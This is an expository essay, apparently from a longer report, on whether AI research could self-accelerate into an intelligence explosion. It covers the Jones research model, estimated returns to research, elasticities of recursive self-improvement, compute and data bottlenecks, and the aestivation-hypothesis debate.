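Even though there is a lowest temperature that space can reach, a civilisation might compute more by waiting for space to cool. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K, and its temperature will fall by a factor of 10³⁰ over about a trillion years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that a civilisation that stored its energy until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits with it as it could today. The paper's "aestivation hypothesis" (aestivation means sleeping through the summer) is that astronomers may see no aliens because the aliens have gathered what they need and are dormant until space cools.

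The same reasoning would imply that a superintelligence wanting to compute as much as possible should do very little for a trillion years. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument assumes entropy can only be put into the radiation in space. Charles Bennett also defended the Landauer limit and developed reversible computing.

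They point out that anything not yet in equilibrium can absorb entropy too. For example, a computer could use two equal blocks of metal, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, that each need one joule to warm by one degree. It can run an engine on the temperature difference, use the work to erase bits, and put the resulting heat into the colder block. Both blocks finish at 250 K, and their total entropy rises by ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or 0.45 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the calculation, so waiting for space to cool would gain nothing.

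The present universe is full of such differences, most obviously between stars and the space around them. Waiting pays only after a civilisation has gained control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. If that matter is then at temperature T_R, has heat capacity C, and faces space at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

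For matter at 300 K, the bracketed term is about 105 when space is at 2.7 K and 10³² when space is at the final temperature, so the factor of 10³⁰ returns. Even at this stage, instead of sleeping, the civilisation could enclose some of the radiation in a large insulated container, use that as the colder block, and repeat the process for as long as it had material for containers.

Sandberg confirmed that the reply summarises his argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides rely on a crude model, which treats the radiation in space as an unlimited heat sink, and that a more realistic model might invalidate both conclusions. If their reply is right, the falling temperature is a reason to take control of matter early, because stars that nobody controls are using up temperature differences that a computer could have used.

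## Checking whether each improvement speeds up the next

The Sun supplies enough energy for AI to grow enormously, but that is no reason to expect AI research to speed up. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Better AI contributes more to research, but the remaining problems get harder, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

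### The Jones model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves a technology. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use in *Estimating Idea Production*, it is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ / A^β

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. For AI, A can stand for how efficiently software uses computation. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

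The exponent λ measures how much research gains from extra people working at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% when research input stays the same.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Growth stays steady only if I^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as I. Economists call λ/β the returns to research. If it is 1.25, research input growing 10% a year sustains growth in A of about 12.5% a year.

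Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation closes the loop. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^λ / A^β, or

A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows even though AI does all the research. The table shows how much the results differ on either side of the threshold, λ/β = 1, assuming that the first doubling of A takes six months.

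| λ | β | λ/β | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 7 years | 21 years | never |

Good's argument needs this condition too: the design problems must not get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them.

### Estimates of the returns to research

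The simplest way to estimate λ/β is to divide a technology's past growth rate by that of its research input. Erdil and colleagues applied this and more elaborate statistical methods to several kinds of software.

| Field | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 0.25–3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 0.46–3.7 |
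| Computer vision | 0.82–2.4 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all be true together) | 1.3–6.9 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises these results as returns of about 1.25 for software. That is above the threshold, but the underlying data fit a value below it almost as well.

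The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows which research input to count. For chess engines, it could be the few people who work on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Suppose an engine becomes 33% more efficient each year. Counting a narrow group that grows 50% a year gives a λ/β of 0.7, while counting a broad group that grows 20% a year gives 1.6. Progress can also be uneven. The chess engine Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and an estimate from a short record depends heavily on whether the record includes such a jump.

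Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that extra research has no effect on progress. Few people believe that, so the result mainly shows how little we can conclude from the data.

The most influential argument that software research is above the threshold comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster. They conclude that the first AI systems able to take over all AI development might create far better ones within months, even without extra computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*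 is more cautious, giving the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself and the chip technology loop about 65%.

Counting only researchers probably overstates the returns, because some of the progress came from growth in the computing power available for experiments. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would not benefit from such growth.

Even a reliable estimate above 1 might not be enough. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them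 in sequence.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but growth does not keep accelerating. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records, but this advantage might raise the limit only once. On Trammell's account, returns above 1 are necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient.

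### Three elasticities

AI now mostly helps human researchers instead of replacing them, so a check on current progress has to measure how much it helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, divides the self-improvement loop into three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

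1. The capability response is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become 1% more efficient.
2. The research response is how much total research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.
3. The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1%. This is λ/β again.

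A gain is multiplied by the product of the three each time it goes through the loop. Suppose a company permanently hires enough extra people to make its algorithms 1% more efficient. If the product is 0.5, the better AI adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is greater than 1, each round adds more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because AI progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as people or chips don't grow.

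### The calibration

To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase goes with a rise of about 15. If better algorithms help as much as more compute, the capability response is also 6.5, where each index point counts as one unit of the logarithm of capability.

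The estimate of the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and computing power have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

No study has measured the research response directly, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × research response × 6.5 > 1

The research response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point has to add more than about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

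They then compare this with what AI seems to have added so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

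ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

### Testing the weak inputs

The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. The ratio also combines figures for different models, since the fourfold estimate is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the gain up to Opus 4.8.

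A larger correction is needed because people are only one part of research effort. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to a 2024 estimate. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The research response then falls from 9% to about 3% per point.

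Another approach gives a similar answer. It assumes that the value of AI researchers depends on how many a company runs and how capable each one is. The research response is then the share of the research budget spent on running them, multiplied by an exponent for capability. A 2023 study of the tradeoff between training compute and running costs implies an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3, though it might be different for today's models. For the research response to reach 0.15, companies would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers if the exponent is 0.3, and their entire budgets if it is 0.15. The true share is unknown but probably still small.

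The return to research is also uncertain, because AI companies have published little about the training compute of models since 2024. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range widely, and the required research response changes with them:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency each year | Return to research | Research response needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
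| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a research response of 9% would already be enough, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would raise the index by 15 points a year, and fourfold yearly growth in training compute would add another 9. That makes 24 points a year, but Claude gained only 16 in more than a year. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Unless progress sped up to match, faster growth in research effort implies a lower return.

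The strongest reason to expect the threshold to come closer is that the research response is probably rising. The 9% is an average since early 2025, but whether progress accelerates depends on how much the newest points add. The later estimate for Anthropic's best internal model is a 12-fold productivity gain, three times the Mythos Preview figure. If the newer model scores less than about seven points higher, each of those points added more than 15% on average. But if labour is only a third of research effort, the newer model would have to score no more than a little over two points higher for each point to have added that much.

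On present evidence, the loop was probably too weak in 2026 for self-sustaining acceleration. It was close to the threshold on the most favourable reading of the staff's estimates, but well below it after correcting for labour's share.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reaches the same threshold by a different route. His model has a reproduction number that works much like the one for an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case:

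R = χa/σ

The ratio R = aχ/σ indicates whether each improvement speeds up the next. Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next AI system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. Improvements amplify each other when R is above 1. If a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, then R is 0.75 and the effect of each improvement fades.

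If capability is the logarithm of A in Jones's equation, and AI does all the research, then χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R is λ/β. Including χ shows that a company could cross the threshold without more capable AI if it tested AI's ideas more efficiently and got more of the good ones into its next model.

Burtsev mainly argues that fast progress does not prove amplification. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress, but it also brings the harder problems sooner, so in his basic model R stays the same. In one of his scenarios, R never rises above 0.2, yet AI's help still brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22 years.

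In another scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and is back at 0.75 by the time AI reaches AGI. This brief period of weak amplification, together with AI's help before and after it, brings AGI in 13 years instead of 24. It would be hard to tell from the growth curve when R passed 1. Like his headroom figures, these values are only illustrations, since no one has yet measured a, χ or σ.

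Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose that at each of two companies, a gain in research capability leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large at the same company and one 0.3 times as large at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but the reproduction number for the two together is 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole industry.

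### Loops through the rest of the economy

AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where quantities in the model become infinite. Shortages of particular inputs do not prevent this if AI takes over more tasks fast enough.

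Under the earlier calibration, the software loop supplies 0.56, so these other loops would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If they did so only by funding more training compute, each index point would have to increase the money available by about 7%. A company would meet that condition if its revenue tripled while its models gained 16 points. Revenue at AI companies has recently tripled about once a year.

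This doesn't show that explosive growth has begun. Revenue also rises when more customers start using existing AI, and investors still provide much of the money that AI companies spend. Chip prices rise when the whole industry buys more, even though a single company's purchases don't raise them much. The loop is also slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centres.

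### Growth spurts and low ceilings

A product above 1 today need not stay there, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and show how this could cause a growth spurt that then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second:

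| Efficiency gain in the second process | Overall efficiency gain | Effect of a further 1% gain in the second process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 0% |

As Amdahl's law implies, further gains soon count for almost nothing, and progress resumes only if AI learns to improve the first process too.

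Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that keeps chips busy, for example, can never exceed full utilisation. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. So even if AI is producing rapid gains, it is hard to predict how long they will last without knowing which algorithms are improving.

The same unevenness could lead to a narrow acceleration. The software loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, but AI's effect on the economy depends on a much broader set of abilities, which may improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might still spread to other abilities. For example, an AI that was good only at optimisation might discover how models could learn from far less data, which would help with almost everything.

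### Faster code and rejected papers

Evidence about AI's research abilities already shows this split. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains an AI model, and the speed-up has grown from about 3-fold to 52-fold over successive versions of Claude. This task suits AI well because it can run the code, time it and try again. But the gain applies only to that code, not to research as a whole.

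*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that has no automatic score. The research questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

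Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. One or two of the original authors then graded each resulting paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the first paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

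The agents failed mainly in judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the research.

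This last result could support either side. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better, and judgement would become another task that developers can score. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, which could have biased them, but the agents' work was poor enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. A better setup or a newer model might do better, although repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

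It is much less clear what the rejections imply for the speed of AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of those companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving known scores, agents that can't write an acceptable paper could still greatly speed up AI development. If progress depends on people choosing the right questions, faster engineering will soon leave AI companies waiting for those choices.

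## Checking whether computing power or data would hold research back

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, usually by training models and measuring the results, which takes chips. According to the compute objection to an intelligence explosion, a company with unlimited AI researchers but a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Each advance would also take more experiments as the easier ideas ran out, so progress would slow.

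"Compute" can mean the chips that run AI systems that do research or the chips that run their experiments. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes only the chips that run the AI researchers and leaves experiments to later work, so it can't be used to test whether limited computing power for experiments would hold research back.

### How far labour can replace experiments

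Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and computing power are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

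Suppose α is one half and K and L both start at 1, so R is also 1. A company then gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more chips.

- If σ is 0.5 (complements), ρ is −1 and R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) = 1.998. Research effort doesn't quite double.
- If σ is 2 (substitutes), ρ is 0.5 and R = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² = 266.

| σ | R with 1,000 times the labour | R with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
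|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and R approaches a ceiling that only more chips can raise. With σ at 0.5, this is Amdahl's law again. A small difference in σ matters more as labour grows. With 1,000 times the labour, raising σ from 0.83 to 1 triples research effort, and with a million times the labour, it multiplies research effort by more than 40.

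Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how σ affects the threshold for acceleration. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires λ/β to be greater than 1, as in the Jones model. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and growth on fixed chips can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

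If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but λ/β has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort because only labour grows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use AI companies' spending to put computing power's share at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour. The returns to research of 1.25 that looked favourable earlier would then count as only about 0.4. For the leading AI companies, Ho and Whitfill start from compute that grows 3.7 times a year, staff that grow 2.3 times and algorithms that become 3 times as efficient. These figures imply a λ/β of 0.96, or 0.32 after the same adjustment.

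### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants done, so its choices reveal σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

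where w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. If computing power halves in price relative to wages, a company with σ at 0.5 will use 41% more of it per employee, and a company with σ at 2 will use four times as much. The estimate from this equation was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers very good substitutes.

The second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments, meaning those close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. A lab whose research compute equals its training compute can run one experiment at full size, or 1,000 at a thousandth of the size. The largest training runs have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't manage with fewer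 experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

Sampling error can't explain the conflict between the two estimates of σ, because even within two standard errors the first is no lower than 1.3 and the second no higher than 0.7. Which estimate is right depends on whether research needs computing power as such or experiments close to full size. Whitfill and Wu observe that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but it did. However, the second version relies more on the weakest part of their data.

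### The guess about research compute

AI companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent money in that ratio in 2024.

Epoch AI has examined the reports behind the ratio. OpenAI apparently spent $3 billion on "training" compute and booked $1 billion for "research" compute, which it was spreading over several years. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories, so Epoch combined them. Assuming that the research cost was spread over two years, it arrived at $5 billion for all R&D compute. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI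 and, among Chinese companies, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

On these figures, OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs, instead of a third as much. The remaining 90% of spending covers synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments. Experiments' share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

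If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change, because the regressions use only changes within each company. But a ratio that drifts is a problem, and this one has drifted since. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its main model shrank.

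The assumption of a fixed ratio is most damaging to the second version of the model. That version uses the number of frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, and the assumption holds this number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. In this version, training compute appears on both sides of the regression, so σ depends only on how staff numbers, which include sales and operations, moved with prices.

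Whitfill, Wu and their seven co-authors later described the findings as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That seems right. The study shows that the compute objection depends on what kind of experiments research requires, but its data are too poor to determine which kind that is.

### Davidson's replies

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the objection relied on estimates from other industries. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for American manufacturing. In the formula above, that value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Estimates across the economy imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times the present one.

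Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He begins by doubting that the formula applies, because economists estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates are also closer to 1 than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might make such changes to research in days or weeks. These points weaken the case for any particular ceiling, but they give no reason to think the ceiling is high.

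Davidson's most important reply is that if algorithms become 100 times as efficient, the same chips can run 100 times as many experiments on models of a given ability. The obvious objection is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, and efficiency gains don't provide more of these because frontier models grow in step. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's AI chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

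That is good evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence that small experiments are enough, because research staff grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for some of the loss. Measured progress might also have continued because training runs kept growing.

Skilled researchers can also save computing power by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests that reveal more, and stopping failing experiments early. Economic estimates measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The sample is small, and the question covers only the range of human talent. Kirgis and colleagues also found that present AI agents are poor at this kind of judgment. Davidson's argument depends on future systems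 being much better at it, which is plausible but is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI could improve by several routes, such as better software around existing models, and that an explosion needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck. But the routes that need little computing power may also allow only limited improvement, as with code that keeps chips busy.

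Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, largely because he finds a maximum speed below about 30 times the present one implausible. He bases this judgement on conversations with researchers and accepts that a sceptic could defend a lower maximum. If σ is in that range, a shortage of chips would hardly affect the start of an explosion but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Making more chips would add little, only about half an order of magnitude a year at recent rates.

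### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure σ much better than company accounts can. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieved. They also proposed testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones.

No published study appears to have varied labour and computing power independently since then. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed such an experiment among the data that AI companies could usefully provide, but noted that it would be expensive. The paper suggested saving money by using AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

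The same paper describes the closest thing to an experiment, a METR test from July 2026. METR had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster, and measured how the results improved as spending rose. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress mostly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept improving the code at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

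The agent's costs covered both its thinking and the chips for its experiments, so the test can't separate their effects. It suggests that the agent ran out of good ideas, since more money would also have bought more experiments. The evidence comes from a single run on one small task, and the cost figures for humans come from interviews.

Ordinary programming is a larger but less direct comparison. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Under Amdahl's law, this gap would arise if coding were 36% of the work behind a release and AI made only that part 2.8 times as fast, though the true share could be different because 180% is the largest effect they found. The study is good evidence that some other step limits output when coding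 gets faster. It is no evidence that chips are the limiting step in AI research, because most software needs far less computing power to test than an AI model does.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if an algorithm's benefits appear at small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most valuable benefits did not fully appear at small scale.

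By an earlier estimate, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, researchers trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more computation each needed to reach the same standard. Most components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Including other researchers' figures for changes they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100.

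The rest of the gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. One was replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues raised the standard that the models had to reach. If the trend continues to the larger training runs of 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. The other change was adopting the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives a model more training text for its size than the previous rule. It adds a factor of 3.7 at the same scale. Smaller improvements add a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude.

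Suppose a new design saves computation by a factor that doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the training run. A company that scales up 1,000-fold sees its savings factor grow eightfold. It could easily credit this increase to better algorithms, but a company that can't scale up because its chips are fixed gets none of the increase.

Such designs can also be hard to discover without large tests, because a change that yields a several-hundredfold gain at large scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. AI researchers without enough chips for large tests might therefore discard their best ideas.

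Algorithmic progress may bring smaller gains at small training scales, which is a serious problem for forecasts that expect software to greatly reduce the computation needed for training. In Forethought's midpoint estimate, training an expert-level AI would eventually take only about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at that scale, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware over the same time.

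The largest figures, however, are extrapolations from scaling tests on models with at most 29 million parameters, so small errors in the slope of the trend become large errors in the final factor. The researchers also couldn't rule out that better settings would have improved the LSTMs' performance. Their study ends in 2023, so it leaves out the training methods behind recent reasoning models. Their total still differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

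*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to show what could happen if chips stopped growing:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 changes nothing, because the better algorithms need more computation than the company has.

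The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they or their AI researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress can't show how well that search would work.

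A gradual slowdown in chips would matter too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat experiments as the main source of better algorithms, so slower growth in computing power slows both training and research. In their model, halving that growth would halve the growth of METR's time horizon, or reduce it by about 45% if the number of human researchers kept rising as before. A doubling time of four months would become seven or eight months. The model relies on human labour, so abundant AI researchers could soften the effect if σ is high enough.

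### Whether data would run short

AI models also need training data, which they can produce themselves where a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass the check. It can also practise in simulated environments, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

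Much of AI research has no such check. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that designing good experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters all depend on knowledge people gain through experience and rarely write down. More efficient learning wouldn't help if the data did not exist. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each task aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to an intelligence explosion.

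Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated training environments for several leading AI developers, reports a similar shortage. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Designing them takes experts in attacking AI systems, and he says the supply of good ones is limited. Real-world tasks add another difficulty, because an AI that doesn't understand a messy environment can't simulate it accurately enough to learn from the simulation.

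Davidson answers that AI may learn how to learn. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so much more efficient learning is clearly possible. An AI that could pick up law, games and drug discovery quickly from digital material would probably have a general method for learning, and might need only a small sample of real tasks to confirm that the method worked elsewhere. But the teenager also has years of experience of moving through the physical world. The comparison shows that a skill can be learned from little new data, but it doesn't show that an AI trained mostly on simulations could learn it from as little.

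AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their computing power to generate data themselves. The data and computing bottlenecks are therefore linked, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between producing data and testing ideas.

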